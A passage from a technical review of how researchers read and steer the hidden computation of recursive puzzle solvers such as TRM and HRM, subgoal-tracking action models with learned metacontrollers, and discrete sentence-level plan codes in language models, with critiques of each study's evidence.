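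If the early steps decide the outcome, noise should help most when it is added early. Efstathiou and Balwani added noise to the initial answer, ran TRM several times, and came close to the best known Sudoku results without retraining. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* tests the timing directly. One run of 16 segments without noise solved 81.2% of its pencil puzzles. With 25 noisy runs per puzzle and the halting output used to select an answer, accuracy was 89.6% with noise only at the start, 85.6% with noise only in the second half, and 91.8% with noise in every segment.

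Noise doesn't help every run escape. In one puzzle that TRM normally fails, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed in the same region and 8 reached the correct answer. These results fit the account in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, where Corbett, Sood and colleagues describe an ordinary run as one noise-free path among many that the model could take. HRM may tolerate noise less well. Ren and Liu found that random changes to its state usually made it unstable, so they varied the input and the weights instead.

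### Letting the model run for longer

All of these failures occurred under a limit on the number of segments, often 16. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed the usual limit and let TRM continue to 512 segments with the same weights. They used 1,000 Sudokus from a list of especially hard puzzles that players had collected on a forum. They tested two TRMs from separate training runs that used attention to exchange information between cells, and one that used an MLP instead.

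| Model | Solved by segment 16 (%) | Solved by segment 512 (%) | Share of the remaining puzzles solved later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 59.2 | 87.5 | 69.4 |
| MLP | 74.4 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Second attention model | 52.1 | 72.6 | 43.0 |

A puzzle counts as solved from the first segment in which the decoded grid is exactly right, even if the model reaches the answer by accident and then moves away from it. The models rarely moved away from a solution. The first attention model solved 875 puzzles and never lost the solution in 859. It lost the solution in the other 16 but recovered it by segment 512. The MLP model never lost a solution.

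Krishna and colleagues then aligned the runs at the segment in which each puzzle was first solved. They measured motion as the length of the change in a state divided by the length of the previous state. For puzzles that the first attention model solved after segment 16, motion stayed roughly constant until the solving segment. The median motion of z_H then rose from 0.238 in the segment just before to 0.878 in the solving segment, where the change was nearly as large as the previous state. In 99.3% of these runs, this was the largest change in z_H up to that point. Motion then fell by more than a factor of ten.

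z_H, which holds the draft answer, changed much more in the segment where the draft became correct than in the many earlier segments that also changed the decoded grid. Changing the draft therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the large change in z_H. The solving segment stood out far less in z_L, where it brought the largest change so far in only 35% of the runs.

The Jacobian differs in a similar way between finished and unfinished runs. The table gives the first attention model's median gains along the direction in which the state was moving and along the direction of greatest expansion.

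| Puzzles | Along the path, segment 16 | Along the path, segment 512 | Largest gain, segment 16 | Largest gain, segment 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by segment 16 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 25.7 | 26.8 |
| Solved later | 2.28 | 0.31 | 392.2 | 26.9 |
| Not solved by 512 | 3.44 | 2.09 | 529.4 | 316.9 |

After the solver reaches a solution, the gain along the path is well below 1, so each movement is smaller than the last. Yet the same state has a direction in which a small displacement grows about 27-fold in one segment. A solution can be stable despite this growth. For example, if a toy update maps each state (a, b) to (27b, 0), a displacement of (0, 1) grows to (27, 0) after one update and vanishes after the next.

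The first attention model behaves similarly. At finished states, a displacement in the worst direction first grew about 28-fold, but after 16 segments it had shrunk to 0.11 of its original size. In the MLP model, it was still 1.91 times its original size after 16 segments (uncertainty range 0.87 to 2.74). That model's solutions may be less stable, though it never lost one in the undisturbed runs.

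### Trapped runs and slow runs

Ren and Liu describe failed runs that settle on a wrong answer, but the unsolved runs in Krishna and colleagues' work keep moving. At segment 512, the gain along the path of these runs is still 2.09. If an unfinished run is given a tiny random disturbance, the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states grows to match the norm of the state itself within 16 segments.

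The difference may come from the models, since Ren and Liu studied HRM and Krishna and colleagues studied TRM, or from the measurements. A run that circles inside a small region with a steady loss can look still on a two-dimensional plot. An attractor may be a point, a loop or a larger set of states. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) shows a related model, Equilibrium Reasoners, repeating a loop of states on a maze puzzle while its decoded answer alternates between right and wrong. Averaging the output scores over the path made the predictions steadier.

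A slow run also spends a long time near wrong answers. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, studied such runs in several recursive models, including TRM and Equilibrium Reasoners. For each puzzle they chose a random plane in the state space, started the model from each point of a 200×200 grid on it, and recorded when the decoded answer stopped changing. On hard puzzles, runs from neighbouring points could take very different times to settle, and the map of these times still showed intricate detail as they zoomed in.

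Slow runs lingered near saddle points, which decoded to nearly correct answers that contained dead ends in mazes or repeated digits in Sudoku. Lai and colleagues excluded planes on which fewer than 90% of the starting points led to the model's final solution, so their statistics cover delays but not permanent failures.

They also studied a small model as it learned to solve systems of eight equations in eight unknowns, using arithmetic modulo 3. Early in training, wrong answers were attractors, and each run moved smoothly to a nearby one and stayed there. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became unstable saddle points. Runs still slowed down near them but could now leave, and the share of correct solutions rose abruptly.

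On this account, a trapped run and a slow run may be near the same kind of wrong answer, and they differ in whether the model has a way out. They cannot be told apart by their loss while they are on a plateau, or by how much they are moving. At segment 16, the runs that Krishna and colleagues' model later finished were moving about as much as those it did not finish. The gain along the path was below 1 in 24% of the runs it later finished and 12% of those it did not, which is too small a difference to sort individual runs.

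The puzzle's difficulty is no better a guide to whether or when the model solves it. The dataset rates each Sudoku by how many guesses a conventional solver has to take back. The median was 27 for puzzles solved by segment 16, 24 for those solved later and 20 for those never solved, so the unsolved puzzles were, if anything, slightly easier. Some of the unsolved runs might have finished if they had continued past 512 segments.

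### Guessing, refinement or unfinished computation

Gradual refinement describes the average over many puzzles and the first few segments of a hard Sudoku, when the loss falls quickly, but not the plateau that follows. The model could still be making progress while the loss is flat. A depth-first solver, which is how Wang and colleagues described HRM, could rule out one wrong guess after another while its current grid stayed just as wrong.

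The counts that Krishna and colleagues give for their first attention model show that it solved about 1.1% of the remaining puzzles per segment between segments 16 and 32, but about 0.12% per segment after segment 130. This decline is only weak evidence against hidden progress of this kind, which might be expected to make unsolved puzzles more likely to be solved over time. The evidence is weak because the easier puzzles are solved first, which lowers the rate even if every remaining run is getting closer to a solution.

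Many failures at segment 16 are unfinished computation, since the model solves the same puzzles when it runs longer. This doesn't show how the model uses the extra time. It might build on its earlier work, or its state might wander until it happens to leave a region of wrong answers, in which case a long run is much like a series of new attempts.

These possibilities predict different results when one long run is compared with many short ones. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* found that, on its pencil puzzles, extending a single run from 16 to 1,600 segments raised accuracy from 81.2% to 83.4%, while using the same computation for 100 noisy runs of 16 segments raised it to 94.6%. On a separate test set with only 15 Sudokus, the long run solved 60.0% and the short runs 93.3%. New attempts helped much more than extending one run, which favours the guessing account.

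The small benefit of the long run is hard to reconcile with the large benefit Krishna and colleagues found. They trained their models only on Sudoku, while the other model was trained on six kinds of puzzle, and their second attention model gained less than their first. How often a stuck run gets unstuck seems to depend heavily on the trained model. Running the same comparison on their 1,000 Sudokus would show whether long runs there also do worse than new attempts.

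"Guessing" is still misleading if it suggests random answers. These models reach a nearly correct grid within a few segments, whereas filling dozens of empty cells at random would practically never give the right answer. It does seem random which nearly correct grid they reach, and whether and when they leave it. For hard Sudokus, the evidence fits a search among candidate answers better than steady improvement of one answer. It is still unknown whether the model retains any useful information from the candidates it has left.

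### What can be read from the path

Whether the model has finished is the easiest thing to read from its hidden states, and reading it does not require knowing the solution. In the first attention model, the median change in z_L at segment 16 was 0.025 for solved puzzles and 0.761 for unsolved ones. This test would be less reliable in HRM, because the state also stops changing when a run reaches a false fixed point. A steady state shows that the model has stopped changing its answer, but one has to check the grid against the rules to know whether the answer is right.

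TRM's halting output is another signal, since it is trained to indicate whether an answer is correct. On 100 pencil puzzles, it ended near +6 for correct runs and near −6 for incorrect ones, which correspond to probabilities close to 1 and 0. In delayed successes, it stayed negative until the escape, so it can show that a solution has just appeared but gives little advance warning. It is also less reliable in mazes. At least one of 100 noisy runs matched the reference path in 95.7% of mazes, but the answer with the highest halting score matched it in only 84.5%.

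A failed run may contain more of the solution than its decoded grid shows. Krishna and colleagues read the four most probable digits for each empty cell from the final states of their second attention model, then had a conventional program search for a combination that obeyed the rules. This solved 223 puzzles that the model had failed. With three digits per cell, the search solved hardly any more puzzles than the model alone, so most of the recovered puzzles had at least one cell whose correct digit ranked fourth. The search still had four digits to choose from in every empty cell, so it must have contributed much to these solutions.

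None of these measurements shows which deduction led to the answer. Two runs could have the same loss, motion and gains even if one places a 7 because no other cell in the row can hold it and the other because no other digit fits the cell. Lai and colleagues come closest with their small equation solver. They separated unknowns that follow by direct substitution from those that need several steps of elimination, and found that only the second kind produced unstable directions. This shows which part of the problem is difficult, but not which steps the model takes to solve it.

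The solving segment would be a good place to look for those steps. Researchers could save z_H just before and just after it, then copy the later vectors into the earlier state one cell at a time and let the model continue. If copying a single cell made the model reach the solution much sooner, that cell would be a candidate for a subgoal. As a control, researchers could copy the same number of cells from an earlier, unsuccessful segment.

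## Subgoals inside a model trained to predict actions

A proposed subgoal in a Sudoku solver is hard to check because nobody knows which intermediate steps the solver should pass through. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, avoided this problem in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They built tasks from known subgoals, withheld the subgoals from their models, and looked for them in the models' hidden states. Like language models, these models learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, but the items are an agent's actions.

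### Tasks built from subgoals

In the simpler environment, an agent moves one square at a time on a 7×7 grid with four walls and eight coloured squares, numbered 0 to 7. A task is a list of colours to visit in order, and stepping on a wrong colour ends the episode. Four fixed pairs of colours are the subgoals: A (0–1), B (2–3), C (4–5) and D (6–7). Every training task chains three of them, such as A, C, B.

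The other environment has a simulated ant on a 4×4 layout with four colours. The model sets the torque on each of the ant's eight joints for up to 500 steps, so reaching a colour takes many small movements. Here each colour is its own subgoal, and each training task again has three subgoals.

In the grid's training tasks, A never leads directly to B, B to C, C to D, or D to A. The test task is A, B, C, D, A, B, which is twice as long as any training task and uses only these missing transitions. The ant's test task, which visits colours 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, also uses only transitions missing from its training tasks.

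For the grid, Kobayashi and colleagues computed shortest routes as demonstrations. For the ant, they trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning and recorded its runs. The sequence model then learned to predict the demonstrations by minimising

loss = −Σ [log p(next action) + λ · log p(next observation)]

where λ sets how much predicting the next observation counts. The model receives the observations so far, but never the task or the current subgoal. The grid model is a six-layer transformer and the ant model an eight-layer recurrent network, each with a residual stream of 256 numbers.

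### Reading the current subgoal

An agent's first moves often fit several destinations. If two colours lie to the left, a step to the left doesn't reveal which one the agent is heading for. Even a perfect observer has to spread their belief over several subgoals at first, and can narrow it only as later moves rule some out. A linear probe expresses such a belief as a probability for each subgoal at each step.

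Kobayashi and colleagues trained probes on the grid model's state before the first layer and after each of the six layers. Accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and jumped to about 50% around the middle. If the probe's labels are the four pairs, which are equally common in the training tasks, guessing would give 25%. The state before the first layer contains only the current observation, so the early accuracy is also a rough baseline for the raw input. The deeper layers seem to hold information from the agent's earlier moves. Accuracy fell again near the output in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

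The probe's 50% accuracy is still below the roughly 71% that an observer could reach by knowing the training tasks and tracking only which colours the agent has visited, assuming every walk between colours takes equally long. The agent always goes to colour 1 after colour 0, so this observer is certain of the subgoal during the second half of every pair. On the way to a new pair, the observer has to guess among four possible subgoals at the start of the episode and two later on. The model needs the same information to predict the walk from colour 0 to colour 1, so the probe probably misses some of what the model has computed.

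### One controller for each subgoal

To test whether the model can act on a subgoal written into its state, Kobayashi and colleagues used internal controllers. A controller is a matrix U that changes the residual stream e at one layer, at every step while it is active:

e ← e + Ue

The added vector Ue depends on the current state, so the same controller can have a different effect when the agent stands beside a wall than when it stands in the open. Ordinary steering adds the same vector in every state. In the grid, U has rank at most 16, so it responds to at most 16 directions of the state and has about 8,000 free parameters instead of 65,536.

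They froze the sequence model, labelled each step of the demonstrations with its true subgoal, and trained one controller per subgoal to improve the model's action predictions. This training took 200 steps, compared with 256,000 for the grid model. At test time, they activated the controllers one after another, following the order of subgoals in the new task.

With controllers, the model could complete these longer tasks in subgoal orders that were absent from training. Without them, sampling actions from the model completes a whole test task only about once in a million attempts. The experiment shows that the model can pursue each subgoal in a new context once something selects it. It doesn't show that the model can work out the right order, because the controllers received the correct subgoals.

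The controllers themselves are unlikely to have learned the routes around walls from every starting square, because each is a small linear map trained for 200 steps. They also generalised better when the frozen model had trained for longer. A moderate penalty on large weights helped, but too strong a penalty made the controllers worse. Random mistakes in the demonstrations did little harm.

### Where to read and where to change

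Subgoals can be read in the middle and later layers of the network, but controllers work best in the middle. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore placed them after layer 3 of 6 in the grid model and layer 4 of 8 in the ant model. Controllers probably work best there because the remaining layers still have to turn the subgoal into a next action. A change near the output comes too late to affect much of that work, even if the subgoal can still be read there.

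Longer training lowered the probe's accuracy near the output but generally improved control from the middle layers. A researcher who judged the model by a probe on its last layer would conclude that its representation of subgoals was getting worse, even though it was becoming more useful for control.

Studies of language models have found similar splits, though not always in the same place. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered the emotion expressed by multimodal models. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering at the layer where a probe worked best did no better than steering in a random direction. Steering several layers between about half and three quarters of the way through the network was about 26 times stronger. That comparison changes both the location and the number of layers, so the whole increase can't be attributed to location alone. However, the effective layers fell in a similar range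 in all three architectures tested.

A comparison of two text diffusion models, which write by repeatedly revising a whole passage, suggests that training affects whether probing and steering work best at the same layers. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that in MDLM, a probe works best at layer 8, while steering works best at layers 5 to 7. SEDD has the same architecture but a different training loss. Steering it at layers 8 to 10, the region where its probe also worked best, shifted the targeted attribute by 90.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 at layers 5 to 7.

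The best layer for an intervention can also come after the best layer for a probe. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) examined how language models represent the understood subject of a verb, such as who will leave in "Ann promised Bob to leave". Activation patching had its largest effect at the probe's best layer in base models, but ten layers later in models trained further to follow instructions. A probe can therefore narrow the search, but researchers still have to test interventions at different layers to find the best one.

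Sometimes no layer allows both decoding and steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in Gemma that marked whether a gain or loss in a gambling scenario was final. The direction also marked this on new prompts, but steering along it did not reliably change how much risk the model took, and reversing the sign did not reverse the effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the opposite. Vectors that made models carry out tasks such as forming plurals, with scores above 0.90, decoded to meaningless word fragments when passed through the output matrix. A controller matrix could likewise work even if it cannot be decoded into meaningful words.

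### A network that finds the subgoals itself

The controllers described so far depend on true subgoal labels, which are rarely available. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the metacontroller, to discover subgoals from unlabelled demonstrations. It reads and changes the middle layer of the frozen sequence model. At each step t, it works as follows:

1. A sequence embedder summarises the model's states over the entire demonstration, including the steps still to come.
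2. An encoder combines this summary with the current state and a memory of past states. It outputs a mean μ and a variance Σ, from which the metacontroller draws a proposed code z̃, a list of eight numbers.
3. A switching gate computes a number β between 0 and 1 from the current state, the memory and the code already in use. It does not receive the summary of the future.
4. The metacontroller mixes the proposal with the previous code: z_t = β·z̃ + (1 − β)·z_(t−1). With β near 0 it keeps the old code, and with β near 1 it adopts the new one.
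5. A decoder generates a controller matrix U from z_t, and the metacontroller applies e ← e + Ue.

The encoder needs the later steps because the agent's destination often becomes clear only once it gets there. But access to the future also makes cheating easy, since a code could simply contain the next action. The training loss limits this by charging for information:

loss = Σ [−log p(action) + α · KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I))]

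The KL term measures how far the distribution of proposals is from a fixed standard normal distribution. It is zero if the encoder's proposals are pure noise, and it grows as they become more specific. The coefficient α sets how heavily training penalizes this difference.

A toy example with a one-number code shows how this favours holding a code for many steps. Suppose +2 means "go to red", −2 means "go to blue", and both kinds of proposal have variance 1. Each proposal then incurs a penalty of 2²/2 = 2.

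| Step | Proposal | Gate β | Code in use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about +2 | 1 | about +2 | 2 |
| 2 | noise | 0 | about +2 | 0 |
| 3 | noise | 0 | about +2 | 0 |
| 4 | about −2 | 1 | about −2 | 2 |

While the gate is closed, the encoder can output noise without incurring a penalty or changing the code in use, so sending a lasting subgoal once keeps the penalty lowest. Sending the destination again at every step would incur a penalty of 8 instead of 4. The loss does not directly penalize switching.

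### How well the codes match the true subgoals

The trained gate was almost always near 0 or 1, and it opened when the true subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the division of the ant's movements into segments "essentially perfect". They show this in three example runs for each environment. The match in those runs is striking, but they don't report a count of missed and extra switches over many runs, which would be better evidence.

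They tested the codes separately with the ant. They drew random codes, let the ant move, and collected the codes that were active when it reached a given colour and no other. They then inserted these codes in new layouts. A "go to blue" code inserted at step 30 raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%, and in some runs the ant turned back from another colour. Codes for colour 1 also made the ant more likely to go there directly after colour 0, raising the rate from 10% to 24%, even though this transition was missing from training.

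These effects are in the right direction but modest. If a code reliably meant "go to blue", the ant should reach blue in most runs, but it failed in 64% of them. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the codes came from noisy sampling in other layouts. The selection method probably also weakens the effects, because a meaningless code would enter the "blue" collection whenever the ant happened to reach blue. Inserting "red" codes and counting visits to blue would be a useful control.

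Kobayashi and colleagues used reinforcement learning as a stronger test of what the codes can do. They replaced the encoder with a policy that sees only the past and chooses a new code whenever the gate opens, and they kept everything else frozen. The policy earned a reward only for completing the entire test sequence, and it learned to do so at a high rate. Standard reinforcement learning on individual actions failed to learn the task within a million episodes, as did a version whose gate was always open.

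This success requires codes that lead reliably to the next colour, at least in the situations that arise in the test task. With the sampled codes, at 36% per colour, the ant would complete a sequence of four colours less than 2% of the time. However, the policy can choose a different code in every situation, so its success doesn't establish that each code corresponds to the same colour everywhere.

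### What changes when the sequence model can learn too

Kobayashi and colleagues repeated the experiment without freezing the sequence model. In the grid, they trained both networks together from random weights. In the ant environment, they started from the trained sequence model but kept training it. At most settings of α, the gate now opened only once, at the beginning. The later reinforcement learning had a success rate close to zero.

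They also varied α and plotted how much information passed through the code against the error in predicting actions. With a frozen model, the gate followed the subgoals over a range of α, and near this range a little more information made the predictions much better. This structure disappeared with a trainable model.

The training tasks suggest a reason. Any of four subgoals can come first, and each can lead to two others, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sequences of three, all of which are in the training set. Naming the whole sequence at the start takes 4 bits, the same total as naming the subgoals one at a time (2 bits, then 1, then 1). Apart from details of the route, the penalty on information therefore doesn't favor separate subgoals.

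A trainable sequence model can learn to carry out the whole task from a single code, whereas a frozen one already represents one current subgoal at a time, and a fixed linear controller can do little more than select that subgoal. On this reading, the neat segments come mainly from representations the sequence model had already formed. A code can also predict an agent's behaviour well without dividing it into subgoals, because a single code may contain the full plan. An observer looking for switches would then find only one.

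### Whether the codes are a faithful reading

There is good evidence that the codes affect behaviour, because the metacontroller learns them by changing the model's predictions, and a code that had no effect would not lower the loss. As with any steering, though, the model may work differently without the intervention.

These codes also differ from a reading of the model's own plan because the encoder infers a subgoal from the completed demonstration, while the sequence model has to predict it from past steps. At an early step, the code may already indicate that the agent is going to blue while the model's state is still divided between blue and green. The code then describes what the demonstrator was about to do rather than what the model predicted. The gate is closer to being usable on a running model, since it doesn't need future steps.

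It is less clear how much the codes leave out, because the metacontroller doesn't rebuild the hidden state and so there is no figure for unexplained variance. It would help if Kobayashi and colleagues compared the action-prediction loss under the learned codes with the loss under controllers that use the true labels. If the learned codes predicted actions better, they would have to contain something besides the subgoal, such as a choice between equally short routes.

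All these checks rely on knowing the true subgoals. Kobayashi and colleagues checked by hand whether the switching patterns matched them, and chose their settings based on success at a task that rewards the right sequence of subgoals. They also found that the metacontroller worked better with cleaner demonstrations, so they removed the randomness from the ant's actions and all random mistakes from the grid data. An open-ended text has no list of correct subgoals, and writers often change their plans partway through.

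There is little independent evidence so far. The open-source package *metacontroller pytorch* reimplements the method, and its acknowledgements credit a contributor with reproducing interpretable segments in BabyAI, another grid world. This is encouraging, but it is not yet a measured replication because the acknowledgements give no figures.

Language-model studies from 2026 test parts of the idea. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the most similar setting, a grid that a language model navigates towards a known goal. Probes on the model's hidden states recover the agent's position, the goal's location and several planned moves. Because researchers know the goal, they can check whether these readings are accurate, as they could in the coloured grid.

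*Internalizing LLM Reasoning via Discovery and Replay of Latent Actions* (2026) takes an approach more like the controllers. It argues that adding one fixed vector throughout a chain of reasoning causes conflicts, since recalling a hypothesis and drawing a deduction may need different directions. The interventions should therefore change with the model's state, as the gate and the state-dependent matrix allow in the action model.

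*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) has an equivalent of the gate. It models the sequence of residual-stream activations at the ends of sentences in a written chain of reasoning as a system that stays in one of K hidden states for a while before switching to another. Researchers can test how well this model predicts later activations, but they can't check it against true switching times because nobody knows when, or whether, the language model changed its subgoal. They could work around this by training a language model on texts that follow a hidden outline, with some transitions left out as in the coloured grid, and then checking whether the states switch where the outline does.

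## Discrete plan codes in language models

Ordinary text doesn't come with correct subgoals labeled, but researchers can create labels by sorting sentences into groups and numbering the groups. A language model then learns to predict the next sentence's group number, which serves as a plan code, before writing the sentence. Unlike the metacontroller's codes, which were lists of continuous numbers, these codes come from a finite set, so a researcher can collect every sentence with code 12 and look for what those sentences have in common. This makes the codes seem much easier to interpret than a hidden state.

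### How a sentence gets its code

Most methods follow roughly these steps:

1. Researchers split the training texts into units t, such as sentences or the lines of a worked solution.
2. An encoder network turns each unit into a vector E(t).
3. A clustering method, usually k-means, places K centres c₁ to c_K among these vectors. Each unit gets the number of its nearest centre.
4. The language model learns to write each unit given its code. In new text there is no sentence to encode yet, so the model or a separate planner predicts the code from the text so far.

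The formula for step 3 is

code(t) = the k that minimises ‖E(t) − c_k‖²

Suppose there are three centres, c₁ = (1, 0), c₂ = (0, 1) and c₃ = (−1, 0), and the encoder maps "She was born in Ohio" to (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.05, 1.45 and 3.65, so the sentence gets code 1. The encoder might map "Born in Ohio, he studied law in Boston" to (0.6, 0.5), with squared distances of 0.41, 0.61 and 2.81. This sentence also gets code 1, although it is almost as close to c₂, and the code does not show that it is partly about education.

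*Guiding Language Model Reasoning with Planning Tokens* (Wang, Caccia and colleagues, 2023) puts codes before each step of a solution, mostly for mathematical word problems. Its main experiments use five learned codes, which the language model generates like ordinary words. *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data* (Cornille, Moens and Mai, 2024) sorts the sentences of Wikipedia articles into 1,024 groups, each with its own code. A separate planner predicts the next sentence's code, and the language model adds a vector for that code to its hidden states in the last layers.

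In *Token Assorted*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used vector quantisation, which learns the centres together with the encoder and a decoder that turns codes back into text. They replaced the beginning of a written chain of reasoning with codes, each standing for 16 text tokens, and left the rest as text.

A code for only the next sentence is a very short plan. The follow-up *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024) trains the planner to predict codes for several upcoming sentences, which is closer to the usual meaning of a plan.

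### Whether the text follows its code

A code is misleading if the language model ignores it. To test this, researchers can keep a text and its context fixed, change only the code c, and measure how well the model predicts the text:

loss(c) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | context, earlier tokens, c)

They would compute this loss with the true code (the one nearest to the actual sentence), the predicted code and a random code.

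| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three losses are about equal | The model ignores the code |
| True code is best, predicted is no better than random | The model uses the code, but the planner can't predict it |
| True code is best, predicted clearly beats random | The model uses the code, and the planner predicts part of it |

The true code comes from the sentence that the model is about to predict. A low loss with that code therefore shows that the model uses the code, but not that a planner could have planned the sentence in advance. A random code drawn from the whole list may stand for a population statistic in the middle of a plot summary, so even a poor planner would beat it. A fairer control would draw codes that often occur at the same point in similar articles.

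Cornille and colleagues come closest to running this test. They report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, for which lower is better. Their baseline model always receives the same code, both in training and at test time.

| Code in training | Code at test time | GPT-2 Small | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 23.92 | 10.99 |
| Predicted | Predicted | 25.55 | 11.46 |
| Always the same | Always the same | 26.69 | 11.81 |
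| True | Predicted | 26.94 | 11.99 |

The first and last rows are the best evidence that the model uses the codes. With the same kind of training, perplexity rises from 23.92 to 26.94 when predicted codes replace the true ones. The planner's top choice is right only 24.7% of the time, and a model that has learned to rely on its codes does worse with predicted codes than a model whose code contains no information.

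Predicted codes help a little if the model also trains on them. For both language models, they reduce loss by about 40% as much as true codes do. Cornille and colleagues also state that the true code is much better than a randomly chosen one. They plot perplexity for all 1,024 codes ranked from best to worst, but give no figure for a random code.

They also checked whether each newly written sentence belonged to the group specified by its code. It did about 40% of the time for the model trained on true codes and about 20% for the one trained on predicted codes. The 0.1% expected if all groups were equally likely is too weak a baseline. The planner predicts the group of the next sentence in real articles 24.7% of the time, so a model that ignored the code and wrote like a Wikipedia author would match it about that often. This comparison is rough, because the planner also has to work from text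 that the model wrote, but it means that the 40% is probably evidence that the model uses the code and the 20% is not.

Wang and colleagues did not change or randomise a code during generation, but they included a useful baseline that puts the same extra tokens before every step. This gives the model more computation but no information about the step. The table shows average percentage accuracy over four datasets.

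| Tokens before each step | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 40.7 |
| The same for every step | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Learned codes (their best method) | 37.8 | 43.9 |

The uninformative tokens account for about a fifth of the gain in the smaller model and nearly half in the larger one. The remaining gain suggests that the models use the information in the codes, though each row comes from a separately trained model.

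Wang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight that a transformer gives to each earlier token when it gathers information. In the 7B model, tokens for the learned codes received an average weight of about 0.007, compared with about 0.004 for ordinary tokens. Codes that name the arithmetic operation in a step received only 0.0012. Yet on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, the operation codes gave an accuracy of 39.5%, about the same as the k-means codes at 39.1%, so attention is a poor guide to how much a code helps. For one generated solution, they also show the two attention heads that treat planning tokens most differently from other tokens. In one of these heads, later text attends strongly to the codes throughout the solution, but an example picked this way can't show how common the pattern is.

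Wang and colleagues also check how often each code occurs. The language model generates each code about as often as the clustering method assigns it, which they take as a sign that the model learned to infer the right codes. But the frequencies can match even if every prediction is wrong. If half the steps need code A and half need code B, a model that always picks the wrong one still uses each code half the time. Counting matches step by step would avoid this problem.

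### Names chosen after seeing the texts

A model may use a code consistently even though no simple description fits the texts grouped under it. After clustering, Cornille and colleagues named their ten largest groups and printed six sentences from each, but they do not say how they selected the sentences. The names of four of these groups leave out a lot about the texts in them.

| Name | What the six examples contain |
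|---|---|
| Origin | People born in the United States |
| Career | Film and television appearances |
| Italy | Among others, a sculptor from Brescia, a fictional marchesa and an American actor with an Italian name |
| Acronyms | Fragments such as "Comput.", "Soc." and "2nd ed." |

None of the examples for the "Career" code involves anything like a lawyer's promotion, though the name would cover it. The "acronyms" are abbreviations, which probably form a group because the program that split the articles treated the full stop as the end of a sentence. Cornille and colleagues acknowledge that some groups, such as "Italy", reflect a topic rather than a function in the article. The ten groups make up less than 1% of the codes, and the other 1,014 have no published names or examples.

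A code's name may also fail to describe how the code affects the language model. When Cornille and colleagues tried every code before every sentence in 58 articles, the true code, which is the one for the sentence's own group, did only as well as always choosing the 18th best. Some of the better codes must have done better by luck, since about half of the random variations on the true code's vector also beat it. But the best alternative code clearly beat the best random variation, so luck doesn't seem to explain everything.

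Treating the codes as separate symbols also ignores the similarities between them, which the language model apparently relies on. In the main experiment, each code's vector in the language model starts as the centre of its group, so similar groups start with similar vectors. When Cornille and colleagues started from random vectors instead, perplexity rose from 25.55 to 27.29, which is worse than with a code that never changes.

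To test a group's name, researchers can write it after reading half of the group's texts, then ask people who have not seen the group to use the name to pick out the remaining texts from a mixture that includes similar texts from other groups. If the name is too broad or too narrow, they will make mistakes. To test the group itself, researchers can show these people several randomly chosen members and one outsider, without the name, and ask them to find the outsider. Both tests should also cover smaller groups and texts far from the centres.

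Wang and colleagues could have compared their learned codes with a human category, since their operation codes label steps as addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, but they don't report how often each learned code coincides with each operation. They point out that operations are an imperfect category, because one solution may double a number by adding it to itself and another by multiplying it by two. They instead trained small networks to predict a step's code from its text. Codes from a variational autoencoder, their best method, were easier to predict than codes from k-means. This shows that simple networks can tell the groups apart, but not that a person would recognise the differences. They also print a short solution annotated with k-means codes, in which one code precedes a subtraction and another an addition, but a single example can't show whether those codes usually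 mark these operations.

*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also names its groups after reading them. It clusters the steps of written reasoning, then labels each cluster by hand according to what its texts do, for example "Detailed Option Evaluation". It also plots the steps in two dimensions, coloured by cluster, and takes the clear separation of the colours as a sign that the clusters capture distinct kinds of reasoning. But the clusters come from the same kind of vectors as the plot, so the colours would separate fairly well even if the clusters meant nothing to a person. Colouring the points by categories that people assigned without seeing the clusters would properly test whether the clusters capture distinct kinds of reasoning.

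### The same code in another context

A code with a clear meaning in one text may mean something else in another. *Token Assorted* is especially prone to this problem because its decoder receives the question as well as the code. Su and colleagues argue that the decoder eases safety concerns about opaque reasoning, since it can turn the codes into readable text. However, a code with 1,024 possible values carries at most 10 bits, or about 0.6 bits for each of the 16 tokens it replaces. The decoder has to fill in much of the text from the question and from what such solutions usually contain, so a fluent result could come mostly from these sources rather than from the code.

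Researchers could check this by decoding the same code with many questions, and many random codes with the same question. If the text changes with the question but hardly with the code, the decoder is using little information from the code. Su and colleagues report neither test. Their sample answers show the codes as bare numbers. When asked for the number of ways to choose 2 items from 15, for instance, the model produces codes 888, 744, 196, 92 and 557, then a formula. In another sample, the text after the codes starts mid-sentence, with "need to calculate how much more money he needs". The last code seems to stand partly for the missing opening words rather than for a complete step, as expected when every code covers exactly 16 tokens.

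On two randomly selected questions, the model with codes attended more to numbers and to words such as "earns" and "costs" than a model trained on ordinary written reasoning did. These numbers and words are in the question, so the comparison doesn't show what any code means.

A study of road traffic offers a better model for the test. *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026) encodes a vehicle's path in environment A and decodes the same code in environment B:

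path in B = decoder(code from A, environment B)

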